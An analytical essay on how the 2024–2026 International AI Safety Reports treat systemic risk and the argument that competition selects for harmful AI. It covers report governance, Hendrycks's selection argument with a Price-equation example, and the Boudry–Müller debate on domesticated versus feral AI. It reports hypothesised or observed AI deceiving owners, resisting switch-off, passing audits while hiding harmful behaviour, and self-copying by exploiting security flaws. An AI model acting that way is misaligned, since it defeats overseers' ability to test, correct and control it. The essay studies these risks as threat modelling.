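# Systemic and Multi-Agent Risks in Government-Commissioned AI Safety Reports, 2024–2025

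## Who commissioned the reports and how they were written

The *International AI Safety Report* is a series of scientific assessments of what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to reduce that harm. The UK government commissioned the series after a summit in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His team published an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. All three cover only general-purpose AI, meaning AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

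Many of the chapters concern fairly concrete harms such as scams, cyberattacks and biased decisions. The reports also cover competition between AI developers, the market's domination by a handful of companies, and the possibility of people losing control over AI. They discuss more briefly what happens when AI agents (systems that plan and act over several steps with little or no human oversight) interact. These topics are related to a more sweeping claim, the selection argument, which holds that AI systems and the firms using them vary, copy what works and compete, so the traits that win will spread even if they harm people. If the reports endorsed that argument, its supporters could cite a government-commissioned document. The weight of such a citation depends on who commissioned the text, who decided its wording and whether any government agreed to it.

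### The Bletchley mandate

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, attended, as did the EU. They agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the term then used for the most capable models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, sets out the terms. The UK would commission Bengio as Chair and supply the staff, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise him. The writers would summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, but would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

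A team with these instructions can only report others' arguments that competition leads to dangerous AI and weigh their evidence, not make a new argument of its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) did, however, accept work that had not been peer reviewed, as long as it was of high quality. Signs of quality included influence among scientists, a clear account of methods, and a fair discussion of objections.

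The secretariat was based in the UK AI Safety Institute, with some staff from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. A national AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced models, research ways to make them safer and advise ministers. The UK set up its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Not every country on the panel has one. Antonio Krüger, Germany's panel member, was still calling for a German institute when the 2026 edition appeared, according to DFKI, the research centre he heads.

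Bengio chaired the panel's meetings, while the secretariat convened them, gathered the members' comments and coordinated the resulting edits. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, the British secretariat will serve until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

### Who settled the wording

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures. They gave the Chair, Bengio, the final decision on the scope, writers and content, including the published wording. The advisory panel had to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat would seek consensus among the panel's members, and Bengio would decide if they couldn't reach it. A member who still disagreed with the near-final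 text could ask for a footnote or appendix recording the disagreement.

At least one member seems to have used that right early on, since the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a section headed "Differing views". The contents list of the January 2025 edition has no such section.

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the panel for the interim edition. The thirtieth country, New Zealand, does not appear on the Bletchley list. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, joined for the full edition. The United States chose an official from its Department of Commerce and the EU chose one from its AI Office, while Brazil and South Korea chose professors and Japan chose a scientist from Sony. Besides advising, the nominees had to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to a companion list of members that the UK government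 published.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that it mattered to him that the UK had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and many civil society groups reviewed the January 2025 edition, and the government nominees commented on drafts. The writers adopted the feedback they found useful, so the reviewers and nominees had some influence, though the published rules gave none of them a veto. The UK government goes further than Bengio in claiming there was "no industry or government influence over the content", which is too strong if taken literally.

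### Commissioned by governments, not approved by them

Governments commissioned the January 2025 edition, but its disclaimer says the text does not represent their views or those of the Chair or any individual writer or adviser. Two ministers, Britain's Peter Kyle and France's Clara Chappaz, signed a foreword calling the result "a global reference point", though no minister endorsed any of the findings. The UK holds the copyright.

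The UK government presented its principles as inspired by practice at bodies like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN. Bengio also named the IPCC as his model in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

IPCC reports come with a summary for policymakers, the short text that ministers and journalists actually read. Governments "approve" this summary by going through it line by line with the scientists until everyone agrees (IPCC, 2024). They "accept" the full report without debating each line, acknowledging that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced.

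*Governmental Approval* describes how IPCC plenaries approve reports, based on De Pryck's own observation of plenaries between 2014 and 2022. A session usually takes a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, amend the draft in tracked changes, and send the hardest sentences to smaller groups. If they can't reach a compromise, they can record the disagreement or delete the passage. Oil-producing countries have objected to the words "fossil fuel" in report outlines. A paragraph on climate justice was nearly deleted from one report until its authors threatened to resign.

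In exchange for these losses, the summaries gain some political weight. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the contents because they had approved them. But after approving the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a note put in the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed every finding.

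The AI series has no equivalent of IPCC approval, or even of IPCC acceptance. A passage about competition in the *International AI Safety Report* is therefore good evidence that Bengio and his writers thought the point worth including, but no evidence that the US or Chinese government agreed. No delegation had the power to strike text, so if the writers left out part of an argument, the likelier explanations are the report's scope, the evidence or their own caution. Still, De Pryck notes that IPCC authors sometimes censor themselves because they expect an objection, and a team whose readers include nominees of 30 governments might do the same.

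### Editions and cut-off dates

The team timed each main edition for an international AI summit: Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. The series so far:

- 17 May 2024: the interim report, by 75 experts. The date comes from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page.
- 29 January 2025: the first full edition, by 96 experts. The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024.
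- 15 October 2025: the first "key update", on capabilities and what they imply for risk, which the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) page also carries.
- 25 November 2025: the second key update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on technical safeguards and risk management.
- 3 February 2026: the second full edition, by more than 100 experts, again commissioned by the UK according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

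The key updates exist because a yearly report could not keep up with the field, according to the Chair's office in PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). For example, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model in the weeks between the January 2025 edition's cut-off and its publication, so Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had become more capable since his team finished writing.

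The cut-off also limits what readers can fairly expect to find in that edition. Its writers could discuss older versions of "gradual disempowerment", the thesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. They could not cite the paper that gave the thesis its name, because it came out only in late January 2025.

The February 2026 edition was still the latest in the series at the start of December 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers a much wider range of topics than the series, including health, education, human rights and culture. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s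 first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the panel has 40 members and a fuller report is expected in 2027.

### Three categories of risk

Every edition sorts risks into the same three groups. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended, which arise because a system does not behave as its developer or user meant it to. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and go beyond what any single model can do. The groups have stayed put while their contents have changed:

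| Category | Sections in January 2025 | Sections in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
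| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

Loss of control, a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is classed as a malfunction. In January 2025, that category also included chatbots that give false medical advice and models with racial or gender bias. Market concentration, the degree to which a few companies control an industry, is classed as a systemic risk. It is in the same section as single points of failure, which are parts whose failure disrupts the whole system, such as one AI model that banks and hospitals all rely on.

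The three categories don't suit the selection argument well. The argument links competition between firms to AI that people cannot control, but the scheme puts loss of control in one category and market structure in another, and competitive pressure belongs to none of the three. This may be because the categories sort harms, and competition is a cause. The interim edition discussed competitive pressure among "cross-cutting" societal risk factors. The January 2025 edition moved it to the part on risk management, as a reason why companies and governments might neglect safety. That edition covers loss of control on page 100, market concentration on page 123 and the societal obstacles to risk management on page 176, so readers have to piece together the link between competition and loss of control from separate chapters.

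### What changed in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio wrote in his foreword that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a tighter focus would avoid duplicating the new UN panel's work. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the team dropped. The section on market concentration is also gone from the contents list, though the footnote doesn't mention it. The definition does not fully explain these choices, because labour market effects stayed in, and they also depend on how widely firms adopt AI.

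In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the panel now "provided technical feedback only". The disclaimer also became softer, changing from "does not" in earlier editions to "does not necessarily represent" the views of governments or contributors. The United States no longer appears among the nominating countries, and Bengio confirmed that it had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. By the report's count, that left 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU.

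### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines "systemic risk" differently. Under Article 3, it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and developers of such models have extra legal duties.

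The *International AI Safety Report*, written by Bengio's team, calls a risk systemic when it goes beyond the capabilities of individual models, whereas EU lawmakers tied the term to what the most capable models can do. Loss of control is therefore a malfunction in the report but a systemic risk in the European Commission's 2025 code of practice for AI developers. Market concentration is a clear systemic risk under the report's definition but fits the EU definition poorly, since a few firms could dominate the market whatever their models could do.

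## The argument that competition selects for harmful AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich trace the idea that machines could evolve and displace people back to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier. Many early versions of the idea assumed that evolution climbs towards greater intelligence, so machines had to be its next stage. The modern selection argument drops this assumption and starts from three conditions that any population can meet, whether or not it is alive.

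### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation). Some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others (differences in fitness). Offspring must tend to resemble their parents in the traits that made the parents successful (heredity).

Natural selection requires variation, differences in success, and inheritance. If every member of a population is the same, selection has nothing to act on. If members differ but do equally well, the mix changes only by chance. And if a winner's successors resemble it no more than they resemble any other member, its success doesn't affect the makeup of the next generation. None of these conditions requires genes, which is why people have applied the idea to languages, tools, companies and now AI.

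The fullest application to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and asks only that each new version tend to resemble the one before. This definition is loose enough to cover AI systems, which have no parents. Retention occurs when a developer copies a model outright, adapts an older version, or imitates a rival's product. It also occurs when engineers train a model from scratch, because they usually reuse architectures and data that worked before. Hendrycks defines fitness as how widely a system spreads, by whatever route.

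One of his illustrations is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow, insecure and increasingly incompatible with websites. Microsoft retired it in 2022 and moved to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a rival's product. This example meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness, yet users benefited. Meeting those conditions is therefore no reason for alarm unless the traits that win are also shown to be harmful.

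### From competition to harm

Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to steer it. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Suppose many companies deploy AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Its owner gains business, and rivals either copy the approach or shrink. Meanwhile, companies drop human checks that have found no errors for months, because checking costs money. Eventually AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors, and people have little say in which traits carry over.

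In this argument, selection happens at two levels. Firms that delegate more displace those that delegate less, and agents with weak constraints displace those with strong ones. Hendrycks moves freely between the two levels, but traits are passed on differently at each. A firm keeps its habits from year to year and its rivals imitate them, whereas an agent's constraints carry over when someone copies its code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or instructions.

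Hendrycks expects AI systems to spread more easily if they are useful or merely seem useful. He also expects systems that their owners find hard to switch off to outlast those that are easy to switch off. Acquiring resources helps a system spread too, because it can then do more for its owner. States face similar pressure. Hendrycks imagines a government at war that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its autonomous weapons but is certain to lose the war without them, and that might rationally accept that risk.

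Evolution sometimes produces altruism, mostly between relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of altruism would protect people from AI systems that are not their kin and no longer need anything from them. He also expects AI to evolve much faster than animals, since many generations of software could pass in minutes.

"Selfish" here is a technical term for any behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends, so an AI that takes over someone's job often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also applies the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less frightening, because "selfish AI will spread" could mean that AI agents will deceive their owners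 or only that firms will buy labour-saving software.

Hendrycks's main historical evidence is the shift from rule-based programs to deep learning. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep learning systems perform better, but engineers understand them far less. The shift shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems deceive people or resist control, which is the harder part of his claim to support.

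He does not think the outcome is inevitable. Global coordination could stop the competition that drives selection. He also discusses regulation, built-in moral constraints and groups of cooperating AI systems that would restrain dangerous ones.

### The Price equation and a worked example

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which the American geneticist George Price published in 1970, to show that Darwinian reasoning doesn't depend on biology. The equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

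Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a member has. For a trait that a system either has or lacks, such as aggression, z is 1 for aggressive systems and 0 for cautious ones. The average, z̄, is then the aggressive share of the population, and Δz̄ is how much that share changes in one period. A member's fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.

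Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if aggressive systems leave more successors than cautious ones, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if aggression makes no difference. Dividing it by w̄ gives the selection term.

The Δz on the right is the difference between a member and its successors. E stands for the average across the population, and multiplying by w gives more weight to members with more successors. Dividing by w̄ again gives the transmission term. This term is zero when copying is perfect, but if successors drift from their predecessors, it can cancel the entire effect of selection.

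The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, so it can't be used on its own to predict whether AI will become more aggressive. A prediction also requires values for its terms, which nobody has measured for AI systems in general. Invented values can still illustrate how the argument works.

Suppose 1% of AI systems are aggressive, meaning they cut legal or safety corners, and these systems multiply 10% faster per period than cautious ones. If cautious systems have a fitness of 1, aggressive ones have a fitness of 1.1. In the first period, the covariance between aggressiveness and fitness is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099, and the average fitness is 1.001. Dividing the covariance by the average fitness gives the increase in the aggressive share, which rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

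That change is small, but it compounds. The ratio of aggressive to cautious systems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each period. The two types are equally common when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 periods. After another 48, aggressive systems make up 99% of the population. The whole shift takes eight years if a period is a month, and less than two years if it is a week.

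With oversight added to the example, auditors find 10% of the aggressive systems at the end of each period and retrain them to be cautious. Competition is unchanged, so aggressive systems still multiply 10% faster. In the first period, the selection term still adds 0.099 percentage points to their share, but the transmission term subtracts 0.110. A rare aggressive type now multiplies by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per period, so it does not spread, and its share halves in about 64 periods.

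The argument therefore depends on heredity as well as competition. An aggressive system can win every contest without making the population more aggressive in the long run, if enough of its successors stop being aggressive.

A 10% conversion rate leaves little margin, though. Auditors must convert at least one in eleven aggressive systems (about 9.1%) per period to stop the spread. If they convert only 5%, aggressive systems grow to 45% of the population and stay there. Even 10% is not enough once the speed advantage exceeds about 11%. Competition can also lower the conversion rate, because audits cost money and, as Hendrycks predicts, firms under pressure will be tempted to cut them.

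### Multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment

Competition also leads to a loss of human control in two other arguments, which are easy to confuse with the selection argument. The AI researcher Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March 2021. "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one. Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person, company or machine is the cause.

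His explanation is the "robust agent-agnostic process", which carries on more or less regardless of which agents perform which parts. He considers wars and economies relatively obvious examples, according to the definition in Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. In one of his stories, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs no input from anyone outside. The pressure to produce comes from the web as a whole. If one company drops out, another can take over its part.

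Hendrycks tries to explain why AI systems would develop bad traits. Critch's stories require only that the systems keep competing, not that they change. It is hard to see where a company that really served its shareholders would go wrong, since it could automate just as fully and trade in the same network. Critch has to explain why the owners of such companies could not redirect them.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies.

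If AI does this work instead, the dependence weakens. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies enriched by automation can then use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse course. All of this can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power.

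The Price equation distinguishes this from selection. If all firms grow at the same rate, and each hands a few more decisions to AI every year because AI keeps getting cheaper, the selection term is zero because no firm is displacing another. People still lose influence, but the entire change is in the transmission term, which measures how each firm differs from what it was a year earlier.

Kulveit and colleagues do use selection in places. They write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", which amounts to selection among firms if the firms' habits last. In their openly evolutionary account of culture, ideas and practices compete to spread, and in the past the most destructive ones tended to die out with the communities that held them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and pass on ideas without human hosts. But the economic part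 of the thesis, which matters most for market competition, requires only the pressure to delegate, not heritable traits.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose ground. Hendrycks's argument also relies on continued progress, at least for its worst outcomes.

### The domestication objection

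The main objection to Hendrycks is that developers breed AI much as people breed dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. In their view, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers deliberate breeding, to argue that natural selection applies to AI. But his examples of it producing selfishness are lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without deliberate breeding.

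Selection by breeders often makes animals less aggressive. People killed dogs that attacked them, or at least kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became docile even though this selection was as harsh as in the wild. Animals are usually defined as domesticated when people control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI developers have this kind of control because they decide which models to build, release and withdraw. Developers can therefore be expected to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

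In the worked example, auditors let aggressive systems multiply and corrected some of them afterwards. Breeding changes the selection term instead. If developers refuse to copy aggressive systems, those systems leave fewer successors than cautious ones, so the covariance becomes negative and no correction is needed.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian than biological evolution because companies borrow from their rivals, which tangles the lines of descent, and because engineers redesign products in large leaps instead of small mutations. This part of their case is less convincing. A profitable but harmful trait would also spread between companies through borrowing, and it could spread faster that way than by ordinary descent.

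One answer to the worry about markets is that competition sometimes makes technology safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. Those who give this answer acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand its workings less well.

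Another difference is that plane crashes are hard to miss and kill the airline's own customers. A company whose AI agent quietly cheats suppliers may profit while someone else bears the loss, in which case its customers have little reason to punish it.

Boudry and Friederich concede two points to Hendrycks. They accept that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They also agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems were ever to "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. They published the paper online on 24 September 2024, about ten weeks before the evidence cut-off for the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, so the report's writers could have drawn on both sides of the debate.

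### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026, the Hungarian biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their paper is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. This is close to the distinction between domestic and feral AI, but Müller and his co-authors are much less confident that developers will keep AI in breeder scenarios.

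Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. One dispute concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite themselves to produce new versions. The trio believe such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry classes the system as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have successors.

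Another dispute is about who does the selecting. When anyone can download and modify a model, hobbyists, criminals and rival firms all shape which versions spread. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners domesticated plants and animals with no central plan. Müller and his co-authors add that even if developers select for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, or an attacker for the ability to do damage. Boudry grants this but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He argues that the harm is real but comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

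This defends Boudry's claim about blind selection but concedes a good deal about harm. If firms that sell a more addictive product take over a market and others copy them, competition has spread a harmful trait, whether or not anyone calls the process Darwinian. Boudry also describes today's AI models as sycophantic and attributes this to domestication, but flattery may please customers without being good for them.

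The trio also object that farm animals are a poor comparison. People bred cattle for milk and dogs for their fur, traits that don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for intelligence, which narrows the intelligence gap that allows people to stay in charge. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of what it is, as he and Friederich noted in their paper, so it is weak evidence about agents with broad tasks and some understanding of their situation.

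PNAS later published a shorter version of Boudry's case and, on 2 July, a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). *Reply to Boudry* gives probably the best argument against the domestication objection. Breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Making a system more useful may also make it less controllable, which gives breeders a reason to accept some of the risk.

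Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that the point about outward behaviour is probably right and "not without risk". He responds, correctly, that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. But breeders could watch a dog for years in the surroundings where it would live, whereas a developer may test an AI system in conditions quite unlike those it will meet after release. If a harmful system and a harmless one behave identically in tests, testing can't separate them, and whichever does better after release will spread. In the worked example, the auditors' 10% would fall to zero for any aggressive system that passed the audit.

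Boudry and Friederich had earlier considered AI systems that hide their motives from the people selecting them. They called the scenario close to circular, because a system needs selfish motives before it has anything to hide. The problem of imperfect tests arises even without such motives, whenever harmful behaviour is rare or appears only in conditions the tests leave out.

They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks language models produce deceptive text because they imitate people, and that whether the deception works has no effect on a model's future copies. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave this way. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people wherever it comes from, and that this leverage could help AI gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation.

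To show how close the danger is, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, including by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone is also not enough for selection, because the copies must differ in ways that affect how well they spread. Still, self-copying is the step that would end the breeders' control over reproduction.

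The two sides have fairly similar positions on policy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, reports that the trio want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under absolute, centralised human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he expects some to escape eventually. He predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

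Neither side offers a way to tell when an AI system has moved from breeding to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds that regulators could apply. In October, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) added an experiment to the debate, using prompts that evolve under competition.

### A checklist for reading the official texts

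Writers of an official report can mention competition, AI agents and loss of control without making the selection argument. To make it, they need to cover four points:

1. **Variation.** AI systems, or the firms using them, differ in some trait that matters, such as how much they delegate or how strictly they follow rules. A remark that companies are racing each other is not enough.
2. **Heredity.** The trait carries over to later systems or firms, for example because developers reuse a model or rivals imitate a successful product. Writers can easily leave this out, because competition alone seems to explain the result.
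3. **Differential success.** Those with the trait gain customers, money or copies at the expense of those without it. Pressure that makes every firm cut the same corners at the same time does not count, though it may be just as dangerous.
4. **Resulting harm.** The trait that wins is the one that hurts people or weakens their control. A passage on market competition in one chapter and a passage on dangerous AI in another do not meet this test unless the writers connect them.

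## Three views of what the reports did to the selection argument

Bengio and his team may have given the selection argument official standing by recognizing it in a government-commissioned document that others can cite as authority. They may instead have diluted it by keeping its conclusions or vocabulary but dropping the mechanism behind them. Or they may have given it about as much weight as its evidence deserved. These are three ways to read the texts more than positions held by rival camps, though several researchers have supplied parts of the case for one or another, mostly while writing about something else.

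### Official standing

Officials who want to warn that competition could make people lose control of AI can cite the January 2025 edition more easily than Hendrycks's paper or Critch's stories. Governments commissioned the edition and nominated its advisory panel, while Hendrycks's paper came from a private research group and Critch set out his stories in an online post.

The International AI Safety Report also linked competition directly to loss of control. Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* quotes its statement that competitive pressures "may partly determine the risk of loss of control", since companies and countries may accept larger risks to stay ahead. An official can repeat that sentence without defending a theory of evolution. Delegation to AI and the prospect of people becoming marginal also appear in the report, so supporters of the selection argument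 can find most of their worries in a document launched by ministers.

The interim edition received a warm official welcome. In a UK government press release, the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao called it "timely and authoritative". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, expected it to play a substantial role at the Seoul summit, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Both had a stake in the report, since Yao was a senior adviser to it and Donelan's department published it. They were praising the report as a whole, not anything in it about selection.

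People who knew the selection argument well were close to the drafting. In Bengio's interim edition, the secretariat gave special thanks to Hendrycks without saying what he had contributed. Mantas Mazeika, who has written about AI risk with Hendrycks, was in the writing group for that edition and the next. These connections could explain how some of the argument's themes got into the reports. They also make it unlikely that the writers left out the mechanism because they didn't know about it.

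The reports give the selection argument only limited authority. Governments nominated advisers but did not endorse the findings, so "backed by 30 countries" is too strong. The sentence about competitive pressures supports only the claim that firms in a race take risks. An official can't cite it as support for the claim that harmful traits will spread, which is the claim Boudry and Friederich dispute.

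### Dilution

If the Bengio report described the competitive pressures and the bad outcomes but left out the selection argument that connects them, readers would learn that firms race and that people might lose control of AI, but not why careful firms would lose ground to careless ones.

In the worked example, competition might lead the auditors to correct only 5% of aggressive systems per period instead of 10%. If aggressive systems multiplied no faster than cautious ones, a rare aggressive type would still shrink by 5% per period. It spreads only because it also multiplies 10% faster, and the selection argument adds this advantage to the general warning about cutting corners. The remedies also differ. Inspecting each firm may be enough if competition merely tempts firms to be careless, but if careless firms displace careful ones, regulators also have to remove the advantage of being careless.

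The published criticism closest to this charge is Dobbe (2025), *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which appeared on 5 February 2025, a week after the first full edition. Dobbe wrote from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how accidents arise from equipment, people and organisations acting together. He objected that the writers listed risks without discussing whether the list was complete or how they had drawn it up. He also thought they had separated technical matters from social ones, which hides how the two interact.

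Dobbe traces part of the problem to the report's glossary, which defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters. This leaves out the people using it. The glossary also defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which Dobbe argues confuses safety with reliability. In his view, safety depends on how the parts of a system behave together. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority, while a wrong weather forecast rarely brings down a plane, because pilots know how to respond to sudden changes.

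Dobbe's brief supports the complaint that the writers split things up, but it does not make the selection argument, because he never claims that traits spread because they win. He mentions competitive pressure as a reason companies patch faulty software when they should redesign it, and he credits the report with recognising that such pressure makes risk management a lower priority.

In *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, Knott also asks how the experts decided what to include. The published rules only partly answer this, since they establish that Bengio had the final say but not on what grounds he made his decisions.

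The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had made a related complaint about the whole field a year earlier, before any edition existed. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" route to catastrophe, in which a highly advanced AI system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She imagines a world in 2040 where AI propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break in through household devices, surveillance has eroded trust and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these is usually considered a threat to civilisation, but in her scenario they make one another worse.

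Kasirzadeh argues that researchers overlook such routes because they put existential and social risks in separate categories and seldom study how one might lead to the other. The three categories in the *International AI Safety Report* create a similar divide, so her criticism seems to apply to the report. But harms can accumulate even if no firm displaces another and no trait spreads, so a report could analyse accumulation thoroughly and still leave out selection.

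Researchers on gradual disempowerment and on interacting agents also saw gaps in the field. Kulveit and colleagues contrasted their thesis with "the abrupt takeover scenarios commonly discussed in AI safety". Hammond, Chan and colleagues went further in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), calling the risks from groups of agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied". Unlike Dobbe, they include "selection pressures", as one of seven factors that they think can lead agents to miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude. They use the term to mean that training, and the choices of people who deploy and use agents, can favour undesirable behaviour. They name competition and human training data as two sources of such behaviour.

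Hammond and colleagues also expect agents that act alone and adapt to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, which is close to Hendrycks's point about firms that delegate. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh are among the 44 authors, although according to the authorship note, contributors need not endorse every claim. The paper's taxonomy shows that selection can fit into a broad survey of AI risks. Hammond and colleagues were criticising a whole field, not Bengio's team in particular.

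### Weight in proportion to the evidence

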